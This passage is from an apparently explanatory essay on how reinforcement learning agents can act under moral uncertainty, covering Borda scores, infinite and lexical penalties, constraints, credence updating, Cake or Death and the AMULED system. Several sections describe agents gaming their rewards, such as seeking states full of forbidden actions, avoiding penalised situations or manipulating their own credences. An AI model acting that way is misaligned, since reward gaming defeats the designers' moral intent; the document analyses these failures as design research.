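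| 2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | C |
| 10, 1, 0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | A |
| 10, 9, 0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.75 | B |

All three sets of numbers are consistent with the ranking, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice among them, as it did when Susan's views were ordinal. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking doesn't give the ratio between the gaps, and rescaling multiplies every gap by the same factor. For example, if we divide each theory's numbers by their standard deviation, the winners in the three rows become B, C and B.

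An agent that is certain of the ordinal theory can make a single choice between sure outcomes by taking the highest-ranked one. Reinforcement learning requires more than a ranking, because a Q-value averages over chance outcomes and adds up rewards over time. If the designer assigns 10, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, a coin flip between A and C is worth 5 and beats a certain B, which is worth 1. If the designer assigns 10, 9 and 0, B is worth 9 and beats the coin flip. Similarly, getting A once and C once is worth 10, while getting B twice is worth 2 with the first numbers and 18 with the second. The agent's policy therefore depends on the designer's arbitrary numbers, even though only one moral theory is involved.

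If a moral theory ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes, and its ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then the theory is cardinal. A merely ordinal theory therefore either doesn't rank gambles or ranks them in a way that violates the axioms.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest ordinal reinforcement learning, which learns from ranks directly, as a starting point for future work. An agent of this kind could record how often each action leads to each rank, and prefer whichever of two actions is more likely to produce the better outcome. This needs no gaps between ranks, but it can lead in circles. Number nine outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and let each of three actions lead to three of them with equal probability:

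- X leads to 2, 4 or 9.
- Y leads to 1, 6 or 8.
- Z leads to 3, 5 or 7.

X beats Y with probability 5/9, Y beats Z with probability 5/9, and Z beats X with probability 5/9, so the agent has no best action.

### The Borda count

MacAskill's own remedy is the Borda count, a voting rule that turns ranks into points. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) uses a version in which an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. If A is ranked above B and B above C, their scores are 2, 0 and −2. Tied options get equal scores.

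The Borda count treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart. That is a reasonable default when we know nothing about the gaps, but it is the designer's assumption and not part of the theory. If several theories are ordinal, an option's credence-weighted score is the sum, over all its rivals, of the credence in theories that prefer the option minus the credence in theories that prefer the rival.

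To combine these scores with those of cardinal theories, the designer divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. In the example above, B then scores highest with 0.70, and A and C get about 0.61 each.

We can apply the same method to the double trolley problem, keeping utilitarianism cardinal but treating deontology as a ranking. With five people on the main track, the agent chooses the compromise of throwing the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.41 and 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.75 using the original numbers for deontology. With ten people on the track, the lower limit falls only to 0.38, compared with 0.11 with the original numbers, because normalizing within a single decision removes most of the effect of the stakes. If we treat utilitarianism as a ranking too, throwing the switch comes second for both theories and scores 0 whatever the credences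 are, so it never wins outright.

The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1, which prefers A to B, and 0.4 in theory 2, which prefers B to A. A wins by 0.2 to −0.2. Now add an option C that both theories consider worse than B:

| Option | Theory 1 (A over B over C) | Theory 2 (B over C over A) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
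| A | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| C | −2 | 0 | −1.2 |

B now wins, although nobody would choose C over B. The doomsday action had a similar effect on variance voting. Kyle Bogosian proposed a broad method that measures each theory's spread over a fixed, representative set of actions. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set difficult to select and used only the options available to the agent.

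### What the theory ranks in a sequential task

In a reinforcement learning task, the designer first has to decide whether the theory ranks single actions, trajectories (complete courses of events) or policies, whereas a philosopher can just list the options.

If the theory ranks single actions, the Borda scores can serve as rewards, but they give the agent an incentive to seek out states with many inferior actions. The best of two actions scores 1, while the best of ten scores 9, so an agent that adds up these scores would gain by finding a room with nine forbidden buttons and staying there without pressing any. Dividing the scores in each state by their standard deviation reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, since the best of two actions then scores 1 and the best of ten about 1.57.

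If the theory ranks trajectories, the agent doesn't need to add up scores over time. But an agent with four possible moves has 1,048,576 sequences of ten moves, and in most of them it wanders aimlessly. The Borda gap between two outcomes would depend on how many of these sequences rank between them. Chance is still a problem too, because an agent that doesn't know which trajectory its actions will produce has to average over ranks again.

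Ranking policies deals with both time and chance, since a policy already includes the risks the agent takes. However, an agent with four actions in each of 20 states has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, many of which produce the same behavior. The hospital robot described earlier had four policies, but two were identical in practice because a robot that hands the medicine to the receptionist never reaches the ward. A ranking of whole policies also provides no reward for a single step, so temporal difference learning cannot use it.

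### A test on written moral judgments

Takeshita and colleagues combined ordinal and cardinal theories in a program that judges short descriptions of actions. They trained a language model separately on three parts of ETHICS, a collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments, to get one model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. The utilitarian model scored the well-being involved, and the deontological model gave the probability that the action was permissible. The virtue model picked the most fitting of 695 character traits, such as honesty, and used a score for how positive that word was.

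The probability a model assigns to an action being permissible only measures the model's confidence, so a probability of 0.8 doesn't mean that the action is twice as good as one with 0.4. Takeshita and colleagues therefore treated such numbers as a ranking when the theory was ordinal, calculated Borda scores, normalized all the scores and added them up. They gave the three theories equal weight because surveyed philosophers divide almost evenly between them.

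They tested the models on everyday moral judgments from another part of ETHICS. The single theories were right in 71.5% to 77.1% of cases, and the combination was right in 82.3%. In a smaller test, three doctoral students in philosophy assessed the program's preferences between pairs of actions. They agreed with 14 of its 16 preferences and 13 of 16 from Delphi, a model trained directly on about 1.7 million everyday judgments.

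Combining several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy, whatever they predict, so the higher score is weak evidence for the rule as an account of moral uncertainty. The test with pairs provides even less evidence about the Borda count, because normalizing within a choice between two options reduces the method, in this case, to a simple majority vote.

Takeshita and colleagues also point out that they didn't test the program on moral dilemmas, and that the crowdworkers who made the utilitarian data considered only the well-being of the person in each sentence, not that of everyone affected. The students thought neither program would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

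### Absolute prohibitions

If a reward represents an absolute prohibition as an infinite penalty, a theory with a credence of one in a billion would outweigh all the others whenever an action might break its rule, because any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity. A large finite penalty at least lets the size of the credence affect the total.

An infinite penalty also stops the agent from distinguishing between actions when they all carry some risk of breaking the rule. A 1% chance of breaking it and a 99% chance both have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer action. The same happens if there are only two options and two absolute theories each forbid a different one.

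Learning also fails, because if a violation follows an action even once, the agent's estimate for that action becomes minus infinity and no later experience can raise it. The next temporal difference error may subtract minus infinity from minus infinity, which has no defined result. With Sarsa, the estimate of minus infinity also spreads back to every earlier action that the agent followed with this one.

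A finite penalty avoids these failures but turns the prohibition into a price. Suppose a robot is carrying urgent medicine along a crowded corridor. It has a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in a theory that forbids it to injure a bystander. In this invented case, the utilitarian values already include the harm of possible injuries:

| Speed | Risk of injury | Utilitarian value | Total with penalty 10 | Total with penalty 1,000 | Total with penalty 100,000 |
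|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 0 | −0.01 | −1.0 | −100 |
| Normal | 1.2% | 10 | 8.99 | 7.8 | −111 |
| Running | 30% | 12 | 10.5 | −19.2 | −2,989 |

The robot runs if the penalty is 10, walks normally if it is 1,000 and walks slowly if it is 100,000. With a penalty of 1,000, it would injure someone on purpose for a utilitarian gain of more than 111 points, which the theory never permits.

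With finitely many policies, a large enough penalty leads to the same choices as an absolute rule to minimize the risk of injury. In this case, any penalty above 45,000 makes the robot walk slowly. But the penalty required depends on the situation. If walking normally added only one in a million to the risk, the penalty would have to exceed 90 million. The designer would have to know the smallest difference in risk the agent will ever face, and a neural network would have to learn values of very different sizes.

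### Lexical priorities

An absolute prohibition violates continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out what happens to rewards without this axiom. They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that any ranking of prospects satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by giving each prospect a list of numbers and comparing the lists *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary. The first numbers decide the comparison unless they are equal, in which case the second numbers decide it, and so on.

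Shakerinava and colleagues get a list of just two numbers by adding an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect. No single number can represent such a ranking if some safe prospects are better than others. Let p and q be safe, with p better than q. Continuity would require some mixture of p and the terrible outcome to be exactly as good as q. But any mixture that includes the terrible outcome is worse than q, and p alone is better than q, so no mixture matches it. The agent therefore needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward.

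In one planning example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, the agent goes left because this is safer, and gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects more reward. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies under this kind of ranking keep many of the convenient properties they have under an ordinary reward.

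The robot in the corridor would walk slowly under a lexical rule. Unlike an agent with an infinite penalty, it can distinguish a 1% risk of injury from a 30% risk. However, it gives up 10 utilitarian points to reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, and would do the same for a reduction of one in a trillion. Outside simple examples, two actions rarely have exactly the same risk, so the utilitarian score would almost never affect the decision.

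Using a list of numbers also doesn't prevent one theory from dominating the others. Utilitarianism has no absolute prohibition, so it gives every option a first number of 0. If we weight the theories by credence and add up their lists, only the theory with the prohibition affects how the first numbers rank the options, however small our credence in it is.

Designers can soften a lexical rule by allowing some slack. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that scaling and adding rewards doesn't by itself produce lexical priorities, because a less important goal with large enough rewards can still take over. In their method, the agent first learns Q-values for the most important goal. An action is permitted if its Q-value is within a margin ε of the best one available. With two goals, the combined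 value is

Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

where Q₂ is the Q-value for the less important goal, and c is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 counts as minus infinity, the agent considers only permitted actions and chooses among them by Q₂.

Minus infinity causes no problem here because it only filters the actions. The agent learns the risk of breaking the rule as an ordinary, finite Q-value, so it can still compare one risk with another. With a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the robot could walk slowly or normally, and would walk normally. But the margin applies at every step, so over 100 steps the extra risk could add up to 50%.

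Researchers have made progress on learning lexical policies, but the guarantees depend on the exact problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that its algorithms find policies that are best on the first reward, then best on the second among those that remain, and so on. It also uses the algorithms to impose safety constraints. By contrast, *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods that directly addressed lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to such tasks. Some agents trained with these methods couldn't reach their goal.

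The equation can fail when there is a threshold. For example, if a robot may cause at most two minor injuries in a day, its state has to record how many it has already caused that day.

### Constraints

A designer can also leave the prohibition out of the reward and use it to restrict the set of policies. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, have an agent choose the policy that does its task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. They work out three simple kinds of principle:

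- Based on divine command theory, the agent must have no chance at all of entering a forbidden state.
- Based on a theory of duties that can conflict, each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total must stay below a set tolerance.
- Based on virtue ethics, the agent may take an action only if a moral exemplar has taken it in the same state.

They tested these principles on a simulated self-driving car with three routes to plan. The reward measured only travel time, so the designer can see how much each principle reduces performance. Forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit reduced performance by 15% to 20%, compared with a car that had no moral principle. Also forbidding it to drive at normal speed past heavy pedestrian traffic increased the loss to between 21% and 28%. Under the theory of duties, raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cut the loss from 16–24% to 7–19%.

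Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow a set of speed rules, once by editing its reward and once by defining duties and a tolerance. With the duties, every expert produced the fastest policy that satisfied the rules. Most of the edited rewards made the car break the rules or drive more slowly than necessary. Editing the reward also took longer, an average of 45 minutes compared with 24. The study was small, and the task favoured constraints because one of the rules limited the expected number of violations to one. A tolerance expresses such a limit directly, whereas someone editing a reward can only approximate it by trial and error.

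A strict constraint fails in the same situations as an infinite penalty. If every speed carries some risk of injury, no policy for the robot in the corridor satisfies a rule that allows no risk. Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the moral principle or the model of the task in such cases. If the rule allows a risk of up to 2%, the robot walks normally.

Credences are also hard to include. When stakeholders disagree, Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to satisfy all of the stakeholders' principles. This gives each theory a veto, whether its credence is 0.9 or 0.001. A designer could allow a larger tolerance for theories with less credence, but would need a way to decide how much larger.

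### Arguments and ranked values

Kolker and colleagues designed a planner in which each theory can have its own kind of value. In the insulin case, the values are numbers for utilitarianism, while for an absolute theory against stealing they only indicate whether a plan has any chance of involving theft.

The planner constructs an argument for a plan from each of its possible outcomes. An argument for another plan can attack one of these arguments under a given theory if, by that theory's standard, the other plan turned out better and was also the better choice in advance. For example, if Hal waits and dies, there is a utilitarian attack on his plan, because he could have taken the insulin with both people surviving, and taking it had the higher expected utility. If he waits and survives, there is no utilitarian attack. The planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number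 of attacks on it, adds up the results and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

Kolker and colleagues tested a longer version of the case in which Hal can act every ten minutes. With two equally ranked theories, one concerned for Hal and the other for Carla, the planner chose a plan with a score of 0.109. When they added the absolute theory against stealing at the same rank, the score rose to 0.237, but the chosen plan still involved theft, so the prohibition counted against the plan without overriding the other theories.

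This is less rigid than an infinite penalty, but the result still conflicts with a theory that forbids stealing absolutely. If the designer ranks that theory above the others, it blocks the other theories' objections to any plan it prefers, and the prohibition becomes absolute again. A ranking cannot represent a 30% credence. Counting attacks also makes the score depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Splitting one successful outcome of a rival plan into two slightly different ones can double the number of attacks.

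Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, design environments in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while pursuing its own goal. Each value has its own reward, and the values have a fixed order of importance. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, welcome the separate rewards because they allow for different kinds of moral reason, but object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, though in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

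They also object to where the ranking places the agent's own goal. The goal can never come first, but it may rank above some of the moral values. The agent would then sometimes put its own success before morality.

### Silent theories

Filling the gaps in an incomplete theory with zeros is easiest but not neutral, because 0 is the best possible score in a theory that only gives penalties and the worst in one that only gives rewards for good deeds.

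The alternative to entering 0 for a missing value is to leave that theory out and rescale the credences of the others. Suppose two theories have equal credence. Theory 1 gives option A −4 and option B −3, while theory 2 gives A 0 and assigns no value to B. If we enter 0 for the missing value, A scores −2 and B scores −1.5, so B wins. If we leave theory 2 out when scoring B, B scores −3 and A wins with −2. Neither method follows from the two theories.

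If a theory is silent about every option in a decision, leaving it out does not change what the agent chooses in a single decision. But over a sequence of decisions, the agent may learn to seek situations where a theory that gives many penalties is silent, much as the firefighting robot avoided the deontological penalties by staying outside.

A theory may also imply that two options are incomparable, which is different from ranking them equally or not evaluating them at all. Suppose a career in medicine and a career in music are incomparable under some theory. A slightly higher salary would improve the medical career, but the theory may still not rank it above the musical one. Numbers can't represent this, because if the two careers had the same number before the raise, the medical career would be better after it, and if they had different numbers, one career was already better.

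### Right and wrong as rewards

According to Knoks and Slavkovik, a reward can express that an action is good or bad, but not that it is right or wrong. Good and bad come in degrees and allow for neutral cases, as rewards do, but right and wrong have no degrees, and on their account every action is one or the other.

Their argument allows a reinforcement learning agent's actions to be right. If a reward function represents morality, an action is right when it belongs to the best policy, even if its immediate reward is negative. Its rightness comes from the instruction to maximize the reward, not from the reward itself. The argument is about what a reward means, so it doesn't rule out training an agent to do everything a deontologist would require.

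Dargasz (2025) raises a related objection in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She argues that rewards can represent only theories that can be restated in terms of consequences, because rewards assign numbers to the outcomes of actions. Philosophers disagree about whether every theory can be restated this way.

One can reply that choiceworthiness needn't measure consequences in the ordinary sense. W_i(s, a, s′) depends on the action as well as the new state, so it can penalize a lie even if it does no harm. If a theory recognizes no degrees of wrongness, the designer can give every wrong action −1 and every permissible one 0.

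This works for a single choice with certain outcomes, but adding up the rewards over time changes the theory. If a lie now would save the agent from telling two lies later, lying has a return of −1 and honesty has a return of −2, so the agent lies. It minimizes the number of lies it tells over its lifetime, but many deontologists would say that it must not lie now, even to avoid telling more lies later. With a discount factor of 0 for this theory, each action would be evaluated on its own, but a single reward requires all the theories to share a discount factor. A filter that removes lies from the available actions would express the rule more directly, although the agent could later reach a state in which the filter removes every action.

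Dargasz's own agent learns rules that connect facts with obligations. In her main example, a robot delivering a package has to cross a narrow bridge. If someone has fallen into the water, the robot is obliged to rescue them, and if someone is standing on the bridge, it is obliged not to push them off. When it can't do both, it follows an order of priority. A human or a program acting as a moral judge corrects the agent's rules case by case.

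The rules don't require numbers, but Dargasz recognizes that the right choice on the bridge may depend on how likely the robot is to push someone in and whether it could wait and still save the drowning person. A fixed order of priority doesn't account for these probabilities. She also notes that designers who implement such rules as a complete moral theory commit themselves to deontology, just as those who rely on rewards commit themselves to consequentialism. Her agent is supposed to avoid both commitments by learning which reasons count in particular cases, but its conclusions can then be no better than the judge's corrections.

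## Fixed, learned and context-dependent credences

So far, a designer has chosen the credences, which stay fixed while the agent acts. An agent with fixed credences behaves as if it had no moral doubts.

### An uncertain agent that acts as if it were certain

Let V_i(π) be the expected return of policy π under theory i. An agent that doesn't know which theory is true expects a return of Σ C_i V_i(π) from that policy. If all the theories share a discount factor, this is also the expected return of π under the single reward R = Σ C_i W_i. The uncertain agent therefore ranks all policies the same way as an agent certain that R is the correct moral reward.

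In the classic trolley problem, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism gets −1 for each person it causes to be hit and −0.3 for each person it lets be hit. An agent certain that allowing a harm is 30% as bad as causing it would get the same rewards, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart by their behavior.

The same result holds in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from a person's behavior how probable each possible reward function is. If the program can learn nothing more, its best policy is the one that maximizes the probability-weighted average of those reward functions.

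The result depends on that condition. If the agent might learn more about which theory is true, it can plan to act differently depending on what it learns, and the average reward is no longer enough to determine the best plan. An agent trained on R with fixed credences can't make such plans. Asking for moral advice takes up a step and changes none of its later rewards, so the agent has no reason to ask.

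### Cake or Death

Abel and colleagues give their agent a reason to ask which act is ethical. In "Cake or Death", a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong, the agent can bake someone a cake, kill three people, or ask a companion who always knows which of the two is ethical. Before asking, the agent thinks the two are equally likely to be the ethical choice. Baking is worth 1 if it is ethical, killing is worth 3 if it is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0.

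| Policy | Baking is ethical (0.5) | Killing is ethical (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking carries no penalty here and future rewards are not discounted, so the agent should ask. An agent trained on the average reward would get 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing. It would kill three people even if it happened to ask and the companion said "cake", because the answer has no effect on its reward.

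The answer is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the agent should ask only if it loses less than that by asking. If asking delays the reward by one step, γ has to be above 0.75. The companion also has to be reliable enough. Suppose it is right with probability q. After hearing "cake", the agent expects q from baking and 3(1 − q) from killing, so it bakes only if q is above 0.75. Below that, it would kill whatever the answer was, so the question would be worth nothing.

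The sum of the theories' best cases, Σ C_i Q_i*, is the right value for an agent that is about to learn which theory is true, although it was too optimistic in the guard trolley problem. With the earlier numbers, the best policy without that knowledge has an expected value of −1.5. An agent that learned the truth before it started would lie and push if utilitarianism were true, for a value of −1, and do nothing if deontology were true, for a value of 0. Its expected value is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3, so learning the truth first raises the expected value by 1.2.

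Abel and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. The hidden part is the true ethical utility function, which stays fixed while the agent's beliefs about it change.

This avoids a problem that Armstrong found. Suppose the agent knows that its credences will change, but judges its future actions by its present credences. If it asks, it will bake half the time and kill half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1 by its present credences. Killing immediately is worth 1.5, so the agent avoids asking.

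A badly designed agent could also go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose a second companion says "death" whatever the truth is. If the agent believes every answer and computes its reward from its latest credences, it can raise its expected reward to 3 by asking this companion. A Bayesian agent that knew the companion always says "death" would ignore the answer. Its expected credence after asking always equals its credence before, so it can't expect asking to raise its credence in a more rewarding theory.

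In another problem, "Burning Room", asking costs 0.5. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the long way round is worth 5.7. The short way is worth 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if the owner cares more about the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask. By my arithmetic, their figures don't support this at even odds, since asking is then worth (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6. The robot should ask only if the probability that its owner cares more about the object is between about 0.63 and 0.97. (The figures themselves are shaky. The 5.7 leaves out a penalty for losing the object, and the 6.5 includes the reward for saving it even when the fire destroys the robot, while the −11 does not.)

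They also argue that such an agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are wrong, because the harm would outweigh the value of the information. This is reassuring only if the information is never valuable enough to justify the harm. If the choice in Cake or Death came up 1,000 times, the answer would be worth 500, and the agent could justify a very harmful investigation.

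Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that the example shows an agent learning to be moral. They argue that if killing three people earns the highest moral reward in one of the states, then killing them is morally right there. They compare the agent to one that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, asks, and does whichever the answer favours. They also think that if the agent's policy is moral, this is incidental. Asking first is sensible because it maximizes *expected* reward, whereas a policy is moral if it scores well on the true moral reward.

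The odd moral theory is easy to replace, but it matters more that killing carries no penalty when baking is ethical. If the penalty were 3, killing at once would have an expected reward of 0, and an agent that couldn't ask would bake. I think a defender of expected choiceworthiness can agree with the other objection. The doctor who gives her patient the milder drug knows that it isn't the best one. The rule is for deciding what to do while unsure, and the act it selects need not be right according to the true theory. There is no conflict in Cake or Death, because asking carries no penalty and the agent then gets the highest possible reward in either state.

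### What could count as evidence

The companion in Cake or Death knows the moral truth by stipulation. Without such a companion, an agent needs evidence, meaning an observation that is more likely if one theory is true than if another is. By Bayes's rule, an observation e changes the credence in theory i to

C_i′ = C_i P(e | i) / Σ_j C_j P(e | j)

where P(e | i) is the probability of the observation if theory i is true. Most of what a reinforcement learning agent observes makes no difference to this formula. A trolley rolls the same way whether utilitarianism or deontology is true. The rewards don't help either, since the designer wrote them.

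People's moral judgments are a more promising source. Abel and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from demonstrations, from feedback or from what people say. But somebody has to decide how likely each judgment would be under each theory. Most people think it wrong to push the man off the footbridge. Suppose a person would think so with probability 0.9 if deontology were true, and with probability 0.6 if utilitarianism were true, because people might recoil from pushing even if it were right. One such judgment lowers a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism to 0.4. Ten independent judgments would lower it to under 0.02, but ten people with similar upbringings may provide little more evidence than one.

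The choice of cases also matters. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on dilemmas labelled permissible or impermissible. According to Abel and colleagues, he found that the network was highly sensitive to the mix of examples. If one person appeared more often than another, the network could learn different moral rules for the two.

Verdicts alone can't distinguish between theories that agree about a case. A deontologist and a utilitarian who believes in following generally useful rules may both condemn a lie, but for different reasons. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes a moral judge that tells the agent what it should have done and why. The agent uses these corrections to improve a filter on its actions, but a designer could also use the stated reasons as evidence about the theories.

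If credences stand for shares of a population, evidence is about how many people hold each theory. A larger survey gives a better estimate of the share who are utilitarians, but it doesn't push that share towards 0 or 1. With more evidence, the agent maximizes a more accurate average rather than learning which theory is right, since on this reading there is no single right theory to discover.

Ecoffet and Lehman describe an agent that revises its own credences from experience as an ambitious direction for research.

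### Credences as an input to the network

An agent's designers may want to revise its credences even if the agent doesn't revise them itself. They can do this without retraining Ecoffet and Lehman's agents, because the networks take the credences as an input and were trained with a different random set in each episode.

The plain credence-weighted reward requires only one network, which estimates Q(s, a, C), where C is the list of credences. Variance voting also requires the spread of each theory's Q-values, which depends on the agent's policy and therefore on the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman train further networks to predict this spread from the credences.

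Such a network can also show how much moral information would be worth. In the classic trolley problem with five people on the main track, the best achievable value at a credence of p in utilitarianism is the larger of −1 (throw the switch) and −5p (do nothing). At p = 0.3, this is −1. An agent that learned the truth before acting would get −1 if utilitarianism were true (p = 1) and 0 if it were false (p = 0), for an average of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0 = −0.3. The designer can read all three values off the network and calculate that learning the truth is worth −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7.

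The network still wouldn't learn to ask for that answer, because the credences stay fixed during each training episode. A designer could update them by Bayes's rule whenever the agent receives evidence, without changing the reward formula. In Cake or Death, asking would then move the credence in killing to 0 or 1, and the next reward would be 1 or 3, which averages to the correct value of 2.

Random draws may also leave gaps in the training when there are many theories. If the program draws ten credences so that every possible division is equally likely, the chance that a particular theory gets more than 0.9 is one in a billion. The network would get almost no training on cases where one theory has nearly all the credence. Adding an eleventh theory would also mean restarting the training or at least continuing it.

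### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil argue that the weight of a theory should also depend on the circumstances. Their example is a robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot has time to save either the scarce insulin in the left room or the unconscious patient in the right room. Saving the insulin is best if the blockade continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict reliably whether it will. They would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates the left room. They would also give a rule-based theory less weight in a situation that its rules weren't written for, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park closed to vehicles.

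For each action and theory, they choose a number above 0 and up to 1 that represents how well the theory's evaluation of that action holds up in the circumstances. They multiply the theory's credence by this number, then rescale so that the credences for each action sum to 1. A theory can therefore have different credences for different actions. In a more cautious version, they take the smaller of the credence and the number instead of the product.

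This can make an option lose even though every theory prefers it. In one case, the initial credences are 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action, while two-level utilitarianism follows a rule where it has one and calculates otherwise. Both theories prefer the left room. The robot's calculations are unreliable, so they get a factor of 0.1. Two-level utilitarianism has a rule in favour of saving the patient, so its evaluation of the right room keeps a factor of 1.

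| | Left room: credence | Left room: value | Right room: credence | Right room: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right. Nearly all the weight for the right room moves to the theory that values it at 3, whereas with the original credences that room would score only 1.2. The two evaluations of the left room are equally unreliable, so rescaling restores the original credences, and the room's score no longer reflects the doubt about it.

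Szabo and Modgil prove that expected choiceworthiness can violate unanimity in this way under either version of the adjustment. They see the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox and don't think it is a fault. In a well-known example of the paradox, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of men than of women, although four of its six largest departments admitted a larger share of the women who applied. Women were more likely than men to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

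The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't persuade me that the robot should go right. At Berkeley, the departments' figures gave a better picture than the misleading overall figures, so by analogy we should trust the separate theories, which both favour the left room. The result also depends on where each theory puts its zero. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, its preferences stay the same, but the left room now scores 1 and the right room 0. With ordinary credences, such a shift changes every option's score by the same amount, but here it changes them by different amounts.

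In a sequential task, the agent might also seek out circumstances that lower its credence in an inconvenient theory, for example by leaving itself too little time to calculate. It seems safer to me to account for doubts about a forecast in the choiceworthiness. If saving the insulin is worth 4 when the blockade continues and nothing when it ends, and the robot thinks each equally likely, the left room is worth 2 under any theory that relies on the forecast. The credences can then stay the same for both rooms.

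### Weights from language models

A designer could also leave both the evaluations and the weights to a language model. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, do this in a system called AMULED. They begin with an agent that has learned a task without any moral reward, and then continue its training with the reward

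moral score of the action − λ × (distance from the original policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how strongly the agent must stick to what it has already learned. The moral score comes from five copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each instructed to judge from a different perspective: consequentialist, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics or social justice. Each copy reads a description of the situation and divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions.

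The system then fuses the five sets of beliefs, using a method designed for combining readings from several sensors:

1. It measures how far each pair of judges disagrees. For beliefs m and n, the disagreement is H((m + n)/2) − H(m)/2 − H(n)/2, where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the beliefs are.
2. It gives each judge a credibility inversely proportional to its average disagreement with the others.
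3. It multiplies the credibility by a factor that grows with the entropy of the judge's own beliefs, and rescales the results into weights.
4. It averages the beliefs with these weights and combines the average with itself four times by Dempster's rule. When every belief is about a single action, this amounts to raising each average to the fifth power and rescaling.

Fusion can favour a different action from a credence-weighted sum. Suppose four judges give action A 0.6 and action B 0.4, while the fifth gives A 0.05 and B 0.95. With equal credences, a weighted sum of these beliefs favours B by 0.51 to 0.49. Fusion cuts the fifth judge's weight from 20% to about 4% and favours A by about 0.83 to 0.17.

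The weights therefore come from agreement, and the method ignores the designer's credence in each theory. Weighting by agreement makes sense for sensors, since a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be true. The four may also agree because they overlap, or because the same language model, with the same biases, produces all their judgments. The third step is also odd because it gives an undecided judge more weight than a confident one.

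The judges' numbers also measure belief that an action is best, not how choiceworthy it is. That belief can be 0.9 whether a mistake would kill one person or a thousand. A theory with little credence can't dominate the others through huge numbers, but the agent loses most of its sensitivity to stakes.

Dubey and colleagues tested the system in two simple simulations. In one, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk and should comfort five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. In a later version, they report that the system attended to 63.1% more crying babies and disturbed 60.3% fewer sleeping ones with a path only 5.1% longer, though a reward written by hand did even better.

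In the other simulation, a car on a five-lane road has to avoid collisions, stay in its lane where possible and rescue elderly people trapped in traffic. With the handwritten reward, the car rescued many people but changed lanes and collided too often. AMULED balanced the goals better. It rescued 38.4% more people than an agent trained on "human" feedback, which in fact came from a program following ethical rules. However, AMULED had more collisions than the original agent.

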